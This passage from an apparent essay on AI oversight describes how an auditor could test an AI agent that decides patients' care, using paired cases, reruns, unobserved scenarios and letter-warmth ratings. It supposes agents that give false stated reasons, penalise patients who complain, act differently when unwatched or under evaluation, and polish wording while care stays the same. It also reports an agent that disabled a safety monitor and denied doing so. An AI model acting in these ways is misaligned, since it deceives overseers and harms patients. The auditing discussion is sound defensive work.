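The ban on certain reasons offers very little protection if the authority enforces it by reading the agent's explanations, because "to save more people" is a permitted reason for choosing A and will nearly always sound plausible. Comparing the agent's choices is a much stronger test, because an agent that treats teachers and prisoners differently has broken the ban whatever explanation it gives. Compliance with role norms is also harder to fake when they require real care, such as an hour with the patient's own doctor, but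 the agent can still treat any such standard as a target to meet with as little effort as possible.

### How an auditor could tell

An auditor should start with what the agent does, because the agent's own account may be false. Askell and colleagues want the reasoning Claude shows to be what drives its behaviour, but a developer's aims are not evidence that a model meets them. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the new version appeared, the company reported that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and then denied it.

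The most direct test is to change one fact that shouldn't matter. The auditor could give the agent 500 pairs of cases that differ only in whether the patient has made complaints. If the agent withdraws care from 50 of the patients who complained and from 20 of the others, it is probably penalizing patients for complaining, even if it cites only medical need in every explanation. The auditor also has to look for indirect signs of complaints, since an agent that can't see a complaint may still infer one from an unusually thick file.

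An auditor can use a similar test to check the reason the agent gives. If the agent says it is ending a patient's care because the money will save someone else, the auditor can rerun the case so that the money would go unspent. An agent that still ends the care had some other reason, or was not responding to reasons consistently.

The auditor would also test whether the agent acts differently in secret, using some cases which state that the patients have no relatives and that nobody will ever hear about them. An agent built to weigh people's reactions will give these patients less care, as its design implies. But if an agent says that it looks after patients because the authority owes them care, and stops when nobody is watching, its stated reason was false.

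To catch softened wording, the auditor could have one group of people rate the agent's letters for warmth while another group, who haven't seen the letters, rates the care that patients received. If the letters get warmer every month while the care stays the same, the agent is learning to improve only its wording, and the auditor should find out what the authority rewards. Patient satisfaction scores would be an obvious thing to check, especially if patients fill in the form just after reading the letter.

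All of this assumes the agent behaves the same way in a test as with real patients. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in the new Model Spec that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like an evaluation. An auditor can't rely on the agent to follow that rule, so they should also examine real decisions. These will sometimes include natural comparisons, such as two patients with the same illness and prospects, only one of whom complained.

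None of these tests can show that the agent cares about anyone, but they don't need to if the respect would be the authority's own, as Anderson and Pildes's account implies. The auditor can check whether the six received the care their letters described, and whether the reason in the letters affected the decision. The authority may not welcome the findings, since a board that wanted A all along has its own reasons to like a gentle letter, so the auditor should report to someone other than the board.
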